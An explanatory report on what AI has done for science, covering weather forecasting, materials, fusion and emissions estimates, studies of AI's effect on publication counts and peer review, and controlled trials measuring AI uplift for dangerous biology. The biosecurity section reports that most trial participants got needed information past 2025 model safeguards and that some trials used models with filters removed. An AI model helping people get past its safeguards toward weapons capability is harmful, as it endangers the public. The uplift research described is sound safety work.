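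Google DeepMind's AI model predicted hurricane paths more accurately than the main American physical model in the 2025 Atlantic season. In a preliminary analysis by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, its five-day forecasts were off by an average of about 165 nautical miles, compared with about 360 for the physical model. One season contains few storms, but the gap is large.

Weather forecasting has advantages for AI that most of materials science lacks. Weather services have hourly records of the whole atmosphere going back decades, in a consistent format. Every forecast can be checked within days, at no extra cost and without a laboratory. The task also changes little from day to day. In materials science, a chemist has to make a predicted crystal to find out whether it is real, and journals rarely publish failed recipes.

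AI weather forecasts still depend on physical models, which helped create the historical records used for training and usually supply the starting conditions for each forecast. AI models also have trouble with events outside the range of their training data. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that a physical model predicted record heat, cold and wind better than several leading AI models.

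That weakness is more serious for climate models, which have to describe a world warmer than any in the records. Researchers will also have to wait decades to check a projection for 2080. NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations with a neural network, can simulate decades of recent climate with a fraction of the usual computation. But Kochkov and colleagues (2024), in *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, acknowledge that it doesn't extend to substantially different future climates. Simulations that need less computation are still useful for studying rare storms under present conditions.

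Better forecasts save lives and crops, but they reduce emissions only indirectly. For example, a grid operator that can forecast tomorrow's wind more accurately can keep fewer gas plants running as backup.

### Batteries, carbon capture, fusion and the grid

Work on battery materials shows the same pattern as work on crystals in general. Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported in January 2024 that they had used AI and conventional simulations to narrow 32 million candidates for a solid battery electrolyte to 18 in about 80 hours. Chemists then made one of the 18, which replaces up to 70% of the lithium with sodium, and had a working prototype within nine months of starting the project. Turning a prototype into a car battery that survives thousands of charges takes much more development and testing, and the fast screening did not shorten the tests.

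For carbon capture, chemists want a solid that picks up carbon dioxide from humid air and releases it again with little energy. Researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech published a data set in 2023 with more than 38 million DFT calculations on over 8,400 porous materials, so that others could train AI to screen for such solids. A good candidate also has to be cheap and last for thousands of cycles. Tomašev and colleagues note that supply can also be a limit, as with neodymium and dysprosium, metals used in the magnets of electric cars and wind turbines, whose production is concentrated in a few places. A better magnet recipe that needs more of them might be impossible to manufacture at scale.

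In fusion research, AI has helped control plasma, the extremely hot gas in which atoms fuse. Degrave and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller in a simulator and used it to hold plasma in several shapes inside a Swiss reactor. Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used AI to steer the plasma in an American reactor away from a disturbance that can end a run. Both results come from real machines, so they are stronger evidence than simulation alone. A commercial plant would also need walls that withstand years of neutron damage, a fuel supply and a construction permit.

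Grid research is closer to practical use. In April 2025 Google and PJM, which runs the largest electricity grid in the United States, announced that they would use AI to process new power plants' connection requests faster. This applies AI to deployment, where much of the delay occurs.

### Emissions avoided and added

Estimates of AI's effect on emissions mostly leave out research. In *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency (2025) calculates that widespread use of existing AI applications, such as running factories, buildings and vehicles more efficiently, could avoid about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, or roughly 5% of energy-related emissions. The figure excludes breakthrough discoveries, so it provides no evidence about automated science. It also assumes that companies everywhere adopt these applications, and the agency currently sees no momentum that would ensure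 this. Some of the saving could disappear if cheaper transport or heating led people to use more.

The agency estimates that electricity for data centres caused 0.18 billion tonnes of emissions in 2024. It expects about 0.3 billion tonnes in 2035 in its main scenario, or 0.5 billion if AI grows faster. These figures cover all data centres, including those that stream films or store files. By the agency's figures, the possible saving is three to five times the emissions of the data centres. But the saving is less certain than the emissions, because data centres will almost certainly use the electricity, while the saving depends on millions of separate decisions to adopt the measures that would produce it.

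Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Green and intelligent: the role of AI in the climate transition*, they estimate that AI could cut annual greenhouse gas emissions from electricity, road vehicles, and meat and dairy by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes by 2035, while data centres add 0.4 to 1.6 billion. Their estimated saving is larger mainly because they assume that AI speeds up the switch to cleaner products, including plant-based alternatives to meat, which depends on what people will buy as much as on what AI can do.

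### When construction sets the pace

Even successful inventions take a long time to affect emissions. In 1980, chemists demonstrated the cathode later used in the first commercial lithium-ion batteries. Sony began selling those batteries in 1991, and electric cars passed a fifth of global car sales only in 2024. Suppose a new battery chemistry takes five years to discover, ten to develop and fifteen to win most of its market. If AI made discovery instantaneous and changed nothing else, the whole process would take 25 years instead of 30.

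New power projects also have to wait for a grid connection, and a solar project would join the same queue even if its panels were 10% more efficient. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) reports that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically requested a connection about five years earlier. Only 14% of the capacity that developers had asked to connect between 2000 and 2018 was operating by the end of 2023. Developers withdrew most of the rest, sometimes because the project was speculative and sometimes because the connection cost too much.

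Research matters more for emission cuts in later decades. The International Energy Agency's *Net Zero Roadmap* (2023) estimated that about 35% of the cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 would come from technologies not yet on the market, including some ways of making steel and cement and of fuelling ships and aircraft. Nearly all the technology needed for the cuts by 2030 already existed. Faster research could therefore reduce emissions a great deal in the 2040s if development and factory construction also sped up, but before the mid-2030s it can do little except make existing equipment cheaper or easier to install.

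New materials can sometimes make a permit unnecessary. Power cables with a light composite core carry up to about twice as much electricity as ordinary ones, and a utility can hang them on its existing pylons without acquiring a new route. Chojkiewicz and colleagues (2024) found in *Accelerating transmission capacity expansion by using advanced conductors in existing right-of-way* that these cables could greatly expand the American grid's capacity by 2035. Manufacturers have sold them since the 2000s, but American utilities still use them on only a small share of their lines.

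## Studies of the scientific literature as a whole

Case reports can show what AI did in one laboratory, but not whether science in general is moving faster, because laboratories mostly publish their successes. Several groups have therefore looked for AI's effects in databases of millions of papers. These databases record who publishes more, on what subjects, and who cites whom, but researchers have to infer progress.

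### Scientists who use AI and scientists who don't

The largest analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics because researchers in those fields often develop AI methods instead of applying them.

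Hao and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. The first training examples came from AI journals and conferences. Experts then labelled 1,320 papers without seeing the model's classifications. Against these labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of AI papers that the model found with the share of papers it selected that did use AI. The model identified 310,957 papers as using AI, or 0.75% of the total.

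On average, scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times more papers a year than those who don't, and receive 4.84 times more citations. They also lead their first project 1.37 years sooner, assuming the last author listed on a paper is its leader. These figures compare two groups, so they don't show how much anyone's output rose after they started using AI. Adopters may already have had more money, better data or stronger computing skills. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, so they think AI contributes to it, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation.

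Another problem is that scientists count as AI users only if they have published a paper that uses AI, so those who publish more have more chances to be counted. If 0.75% of papers used AI purely at random, a scientist with ten papers would have a 7% chance of having at least one AI paper, and a scientist with 100 papers would have a 53% chance. Prolific scientists would be overrepresented among AI users even if AI had no effect on output. The threefold gap is therefore a poor guide to what a typical scientist would gain from using AI.

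### Whether AI narrows science

Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. They used a model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. In each field, they drew random samples of 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others and measured the distance from each sample's centre to its farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers, which does not mean that they covered 4.63% fewer topics. They also found that AI papers cluster where data are plentiful.

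This result comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it. While AI papers are under 1% of the total, the rest of science can still cover as wide a range of topics as before. AI narrows science as a whole only if it draws researchers away from other questions, which becomes more likely as the share of AI papers grows.

Hao and colleagues' third finding is that AI papers lead to 22% less engagement between scientists, measured by how often papers that cite the same original paper also cite each other. Ten such papers could have up to 45 citations among themselves. If ten papers citing a conventional study had nine, ten papers citing an AI study would have about seven. They describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many groups work on the same popular problem without building on one another's results.

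The political scientist Henry Farrell shares this concern. In *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, published in Programmable Mutter, he argues that scientists under pressure to publish copy whatever kind of paper gets through review, and that language models are very good at producing more papers of that kind.

A Google DeepMind employee objected in a comment on Programmable Mutter that the method may itself create the narrowness it finds. Selecting papers by terms such as "neural network" yields papers that share a vocabulary, and shared vocabulary also brings papers closer together in the 768-dimensional space. The commenter added that, according to Hao and colleagues, the papers citing AI work cover a 3.46% wider range than those citing other work. A method that both heart specialists and geologists use will collect citations from people who have no reason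 to cite each other, so low engagement among the citing papers could be a sign of a widely useful tool. Google DeepMind has an interest in this reading, but the objection is a good one. Another reader complained that the definition of AI includes decades-old statistical methods such as principal component analysis, so the trends may have little to do with modern AI.

If AI were already narrowing science as a whole, recent papers should resemble each other more than older ones do. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They measured how much words and technical terms overlapped between random pairs of papers from each year. The overlap barely changed in physics and mathematics. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since 2015, but that trend slowed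 slightly after 2021. Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to converge faster after 2022, but most of that convergence disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about things like licences and authors' contributions.

This is fairly good evidence against a large, general narrowing up to 2025. It is weaker evidence about small specialities, because two papers drawn at random from all of medicine have almost nothing in common to begin with.

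### Preprints written with language models

Most of Hao and colleagues' data predate chatbots. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots' effects directly, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints come from the archives arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

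Kusumegi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its wording with the originals. They flagged later abstracts that resembled the rewrites, and assumed that an author adopted a language model in the month of their first flagged paper. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to similar authors who had no flagged papers.

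The gains also varied with the author's background, which Kusumegi and colleagues inferred from names and institutions. Authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained between 23.7% (arXiv) and 46.2% (SSRN). Those with Asian names at Asian institutions gained 43.0% on arXiv, 89.3% on bioRxiv and nearly as much on SSRN. One would expect this pattern if language models mainly save people the work of writing in a second language.

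However, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that the method produces gains even when nothing has changed. Suppose an author writes two papers a month on average, and the detector flags 15% of papers at random. The month before the first flag has no flagged papers, so it tends to be a month in which the author wrote less, 1.7 papers on average. Afterwards the author returns to the usual two, which looks like an 18% rise.

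Renault and colleagues then replaced the detector with meaningless rules. When they flagged abstracts containing "data", "paper" or "find", output appeared to rise by about 45%, compared with 43% in their reconstruction of the original analysis. Flagging abstracts at random produced an apparent rise of about 35%.

In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), the original team, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, accepted that the timing problem was real but argued that it didn't explain everything. They identified LLM adopters from papers posted in 2023, then compared the same people's output in the first halves of 2022 and 2024. Output rose by 17% to 25%, depending on how strict the detector was. This comparison avoids the timing problem but has no control group, so anything else that changed between those years could have contributed to the rise. A second comparison,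 which included future adopters among the controls, gave a rise of about 7%, which they consider a lower bound.

The smaller figures are much more credible than the original 23.7% to 89.3%. If a paper were a fair unit of research, 1,000 adopters would produce the same amount of research as 1,070 to 1,250 people without AI. But even these figures don't establish that AI caused the rise, because someone about to finish several projects has more reason to try a writing tool.

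### Polished writing and weaker papers

Counting papers would be a worse way to measure research if AI made papers easier to write without making them better. Kusumegi and colleagues tested this by measuring the complexity of the writing from the length of sentences and words. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers.

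Papers posted in 2023 or later had at most 18 months to get published before the data ended, so publication is a rough measure of quality. But reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine learning conference showed the same reversal. Editors could once treat sophisticated prose as a weak sign of careful work, but the result means that it has become a misleading sign. This doesn't mean that AI-assisted papers are worse on average.

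The same study also found that, after adopting language models, authors cited more recent and slightly less famous work and were 11.9% more likely to cite books. This is some evidence against the fear that AI directs everyone to the same few well-known papers.

### When output grows and progress does not

Even a large rise in the number of sound papers might not speed up science. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the production-progress paradox in their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?* The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures available, stayed level or slowed down. They cite falling research productivity and a survey in which scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries from recent decades as roughly as important as earlier ones, even though funding and staff had grown enormously. They also note that 90% of the discoveries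 honoured with a Nobel Prize in 1970 were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 only half were. Either great discoveries have become rarer or committees take longer to recognise them.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the overproduction of papers is part of the cause. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when the number grows they rely more on those that are already famous. It then becomes harder to get new ideas read, and authors learn to stay close to familiar ones. Narayanan and Kapoor compare using AI to write more papers to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

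They expect AI to do harm in other ways. Machine learning had already led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields, and few reviewers check code. AI can also make good predictions from a bad theory, which may stop scientists from abandoning it. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' positions very well by adding more and more small circles to their orbits.

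The rate of progress has stayed flat while the number of papers has grown, but this doesn't distinguish between two explanations with opposite implications for automated research. Ideas may have become harder to find, in which case the additional researchers kept progress from slowing further, and thousands more would help. But thousands more could make things worse if overproduction is holding science back. Narayanan and Kapoor think harder ideas can explain only part of the slowdown, because new fields keep opening up with easy questions.

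The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument came from a reader commenting on their essay, who objected that it deals with systems like the language models of July 2025, while forecasts of a century's progress in a decade are about far more capable ones. An AI that only drafts papers adds to the backlog researchers have to evaluate, but one that reliably checks papers, finds the important ones and explains them would help researchers get through it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could help find errors, but they expect little improvement unless journals and funders reward such work.

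Mathematics provides evidence for both sides, since OpenAI's October proofs do more than add to the number of papers, but people still have to understand them. In fields that depend on laboratory validation, checking papers faster would remove only one of the delays.

A review by Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, finds good evidence that the technology benefits individual researchers, but not that it speeds up science as a whole.

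### More submissions than reviewers can handle

Peer review is one of the bottlenecks in research, and its workload can grow quickly. In November 2026, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, the public list of papers submitted to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, contained 1,665 papers. The programme committee gives a figure of about 800 for the two previous editions, so submissions have at least doubled. If each paper needs three reviews, the committee has to find about 5,000 reviews.

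In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. It adopted several experimental rules in response:

- No author may submit more than five papers.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names.
- Each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

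The public list puts authors' reputations at risk if they submit careless work, and the video makes it harder to submit a proof that none of them understands. Neither rule reduces the work of checking a proof. Submissions also rose this much with the limit of five already in place. Some of the increase may well be good research, since AI has been solving hard problems in this field, but reviewers have to read a paper to find out whether it is good.

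Invented references are becoming more common in biomedical papers. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million papers that found one invented reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023. Software could catch these errors by looking up each reference. Only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose help from a language model. Authors have little reason to disclose it, because readers who learn of such help rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale.

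The supply of reviewers could shrink as well. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) worries that institutions will buy computing power instead of training doctoral students, and later lack people who can judge what the machines produce. Hao and colleagues found that teams on AI papers had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other papers. This difference fits Jeannot's concern, though it may partly arise because computational projects need fewer people.

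### Thousands of agents and one dataset

Agents can also fill journals with false results even when their code has no mistakes. Scientists commonly call a result statistically significant if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong, is below 5%. When there is no real effect, about one test in 20 will still pass. Trying many analyses and reporting only the ones that pass is called p-hacking. According to The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?*, running thousands of agents on one open dataset seems likely to lead to "industrial-scale p-hacking".

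Suppose a public set of brain recordings lets agents test 1,000 possible links between brain activity and behaviour, of which 50 are real. A single test detects a real link 80% of the time. The table shows what the agents would report on average.

| Procedure | Real links reported | False links reported | Share of reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test of each link | 40 | 48 | 54% |
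| Ten different analyses of each link, reporting any that pass | 50 | 381 | 88% |
| The findings in the second row, tested once more on new data | 40 | 19 | 32% |

The second row assumes the ten analyses are independent, which gives each false link a 40% chance of passing at least once. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the real number would fall between the first two rows. Agents do try many analyses. Claude Code did so in the immigration experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, but its estimates stayed fairly close to those of the human teams.

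Cheap labour also encourages people to test less promising ideas. If agents tested 10,000 links instead of 1,000, and the additional 9,000 were all false, testing each link once would produce about 500 false findings and the same 40 real ones. A human team that could run only 20 tests would choose them more carefully.

The Transmitter suggests borrowing a method from machine learning competitions. Agents would form hypotheses by exploring a public dataset, and the organisers would test them on data they had kept private. The third row shows why this helps. The method works only if the organisers limit the number of attempts, because thousands of agents that can query the private data repeatedly will eventually find chance patterns there too. Even if a hundred agents find the same pattern in the same data, they have not replicated it.

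Agents could make some findings more reliable. One neuroscience archive holds more than 1,000 datasets, and few researchers have time to learn to use more than a handful. If agents can learn the quirks of each dataset, they could check a result from one laboratory against recordings from dozens of others.

### Data that end before agents became capable

Kusumegi and colleagues' sample of preprints ends in June 2024, before the first reasoning models. Bekkerman and colleagues' sample of papers ends in 2025, and at the start of 2026 even OpenAI's median researcher used coding agents only modestly. Hao and colleagues cover the first years of generative AI but describe those results as preliminary. The studies therefore measure the effects of older machine learning and of chatbots that help with writing. They can't show what happens when agents carry out much of a project, and a lack of visible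 change before 2026 is weak evidence about later years.

Papers also appear long after the work behind them. A biology project that began with agents in mid-2026 may not reach a journal until 2028, and its value may take another decade to become clear.

AI's contribution will get harder to detect. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the word "delve", once a well-known sign of ChatGPT, was nearly absent from papers before 2023, peaked in 2024 and declined sharply in 2025. A detector trained on text from GPT-3.5 will miss text from newer models. It will also miss an agent's work if the agent designed the experiment and analysed the data but a person wrote the paper. Researchers who want to measure the effect of agents will need records of which projects used them and for what. They will then have to track whether the results replicate and are put to use.

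## Controlled trials of AI help with dangerous biology

To find out whether AI makes science more dangerous, researchers run trials that compare how well people with and without AI do at biology that resembles the dangerous kind. Counting papers would not show this, because people who plan to do harm do not publish. AI has helped people a great deal with questions on a screen and much less with laboratory work, though the best laboratory trial used models from mid-2025.

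### Help for novices and help for experts

Harmful and beneficial biology require many of the same basic skills, so trials can use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. Most trials measure the uplift from AI by comparing people who have it with people who have only the internet.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes between uplift from doing complex research tasks faster and uplift from needing less human expertise. Needing less expertise mainly helps novices, so more people could do harm. Experts gain more from speed and from help outside their own speciality, which increases what they could do, possibly including making weapons that nobody has made before. A count of effective researchers doesn't show this difference, because a thousand extra effective researchers could be a thousand newly competent beginners or ten experts who each get a hundred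 times as much done.

Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with making known weapons and help with developing new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

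### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site ran the largest public laboratory trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, while earlier laboratory trials had ten or fewer. Each participant had up to 156 hours over eight weeks to complete five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with a goal for each task but no instructions.

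Active Site randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. The assessors did not know who had used AI. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
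| The core task with the clearest gain | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Estimate for a typical task of this kind | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row is a null result, but it rests on four successes with AI and five without. Two more successes with AI would have reversed the order. The interval runs from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to more than two and a half times the rate without AI, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from such a low rate, the trial would have needed between 250 and 300 people in each group.

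The last row comes from an analysis that uses more of the data, which Hong and colleagues devised after seeing how few people had finished. It gives a probability of about 86% that AI helped. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Many of them got further without finishing, which could matter if someone had more than eight weeks.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

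### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Some people took the null result as evidence that AI cannot supply tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from doing laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by the nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They looked at one task in which participants had to choose from supplied materials and decide how to combine them before doing any work by hand.

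In the AI group, 60 people requested materials and 12 succeeded. According to their notebooks, only 29 ended up using a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, so the rest could not have succeeded however skilled they were. The success rate among those 29 was 41%. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, which made it seem that most people failed at the hands-on work, but many had requested several options at once.

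If all 60 had started from a workable choice and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, wrong advice accounted for some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

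In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) had already disputed the idea that inexperience keeps people safe, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025) make a similar case in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, citing a Norwegian extremist who managed complex chemistry. But one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and chemistry is a different skill from keeping living things alive.

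The Active Site trial gives a better estimate of how strong a barrier inexperience is. Five of the 76 people without AI completed the core tasks in eight weeks, so inexperience does not stop everyone. But the other 71 failed even though they had a good laboratory, free materials and no need to work in secret.

Robots could weaken the barrier further. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026), written by a data scientist with a background in biodefence, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. The person making the request doesn't need to know how to do the work. Skilled people still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed some of its failures. Its developers did not measure how much it would help a novice.

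### Questions and written plans

Trials on a computer are cheaper than laboratory trials, and one of them produced the largest gain. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology test sets, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with 2025 models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). With the models, they also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four tests with expert scores.

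AI helped a lot, even with generous allowances for the study's limitations, but the size of the gain is less certain than the interval suggests. Ten participants switched between having AI and not having it from task to task, while the other 47 mostly did a single task under one condition. Some questions were available online. The largest gain Zhang and colleagues describe on any one test is about fourfold, so 4.16 is unlikely to be a simple average of the eight. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their scores may understate what they know.

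The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, perhaps because the novices could not tell good advice from bad. This also happened in the laboratory, where a wrong answer wasted days of work.

Other trials ask people to write a plan for an attack, which experts grade. RAND compared 15 teams, some with models from summer 2023 and some without, and found no significant difference between them (p = 0.64). OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, with 100 participants, found at most a mild uplift that was not statistically significant. Both trials are too old to show how much current models would help.

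Amazon ran a much larger trial on a pre-release model, which Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. It had 527 participants across four kinds of weapon, including 139 in biology. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Of the 139, 49 had the model from the start, 45 had only a search engine, and 45 wrote a plan with a search engine and later revised it with the model. Graders did not know which group each plan came from.

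The model gave no "material uplift" in biology, but it did for radiological weapons, so the design can detect an effect. (Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer passed the threshold when retested.) However, a gain counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Where graders estimated a chance of success, a fourfold increase from 3% to 12% would not have counted. The biology result is therefore stronger evidence against a large improvement in the quality of plans than against a large relative increase in a small risk.

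### Experts with AI

The main evidence on experts comes from AI companies, whose trials are small. In 2025, Anthropic ran trials of how much Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 helped participants plan how to acquire a weapon. The uplift was large enough to contribute to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported two exercises with Claude Mythos 5, one harmful in theme and one beneficial. In the first, five teams of three worked on a catastrophic scenario. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, someone with operational experience and someone skilled at using language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers who tested their plans found critical gaps in every one. These teams had no comparison group working without AI, and people often misjudge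 how much AI helps them, as METR found with software developers.

In the beneficial exercise, six pairs, each made up of a biologist and an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist scored higher than every pair with one on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

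Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but with only six pairs, a random ranking would put generalists in the top two places one time in five. The time saving is more striking, at about 36 times if 16 hours is two working days. But the graders estimated it, and it covers only writing a strategy, not growing any plants.

A later exercise gives a much lower figure. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November system card, in which graders estimated that the reports would have taken 15 working days without the new model. The scenarios were different, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the newer model is less useful. For reports written with the weaker Claude Opus 5.5, the estimate was 8.4 days. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model seems to have helped people write plans faster, but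 experts did not think the plans would work. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold for replacing rare experts, but wants the company to specify what result would cross it.

It is still unclear whether novices or experts gain more from AI help. In its chemistry tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more capable when used by people with more expertise, although non-experts also benefited. Experts can correct a bad plan before acting on it, but novices have more room to improve on written answers.

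### What a benchmark score measures

Most companies rely more on question-based benchmarks than on trials, because a benchmark takes hours to run instead of months. The Virology Capabilities Test, a well-known example, asks about practical problems in laboratory work. For each question, the model must pick every true statement from a list of four to ten. Random guessing would succeed about one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten, so a high score requires real knowledge.

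In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on this test's questions in their own specialities, according to METR's (2026) post on lessons from the Active Site trial. Mythos 5 scored 56%, compared with an average of 22% for experts. Yet novices with access to o3's generation of models did not complete significantly more of the laboratory work. The test measures whether a model can answer a well-posed question about a problem, but a beginner may not notice the problem or may describe it badly.

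Benchmarks also become less informative as scores rise. Epoch AI examined the biology evaluations of eight AI companies and found that scores on all the publicly described benchmarks had quickly reached their ceilings. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real risk. A small rise in an average score can therefore hide a larger rise on those difficult tasks.

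Turner's review *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) examines the gap between these measurements and an estimate of real-world risk. A high score can lead to an attack only if someone wants to cause harm, obtains materials, does the laboratory work and avoids detection, none of which benchmarks measure directly.

A hypothetical example shows how much the other conditions matter. Suppose a person who already intends harm has a 20% chance of devising a sound plan, a 10% chance of getting the materials, a 10% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 50% chance of escaping notice. Their overall chance of success is 0.1%. If AI raises the chance of a sound plan to 80%, the overall chance rises to 0.4%. This quadruples a very low risk, and the total risk depends on how many such people there are. The increase would be smaller if the people who needed help with planning were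 also the worst in the laboratory, and larger if AI also helped with the other stages. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute made a similar adjustment, associating a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Whether harmful and ordinary gains match

If AI helped dangerous and beneficial research equally, trials run under the same conditions should find similar gains on both kinds of task. No published trial has compared them properly. Gains on basic laboratory tasks should be nearly the same, because both kinds of research involve the same tasks. Active Site's participants were learning skills that any biology student might learn.

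How much AI helps people still depends on what other help they have. A student can ask a supervisor why an experiment failed, while someone with a harmful purpose would take a risk by asking anyone. AI could therefore help the person working in secret more than the student, even if it gave them both the same answers. But ordinary research can use a partial result, whereas an attack that fails at one stage may achieve nothing.

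The evidence on harder tasks is mixed. Among Zhang and colleagues' test sets, the largest gain was on one about human pathogens, but one test doesn't establish that AI helps more with hazardous subjects. In Anthropic's two June exercises, by contrast, the plans for protecting a crop were impressive and those for causing harm were critically flawed. However, the teams, tasks and review methods all differed, and nobody tried out either set of plans. The model was overconfident, preferred complicated designs to simple ones that were more likely to work, and needed an expert to catch its mistakes. These weaknesses also limit it in ordinary science, so fixing them for honest researchers would probably make the model more useful for harmful work too.

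Safeguards can separate the two kinds of gain, at least for people using a company's own service. Anthropic gave the teams in its harmful exercise a version of Mythos 5 without the usual refusals, so the results show the model's capability rather than what the public could get from it. Under the arrangement for Anthropic's current model, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work can apply for access to Mythos. Such safeguards can fail. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting the information they needed from the 2025 models, despite the safeguards.

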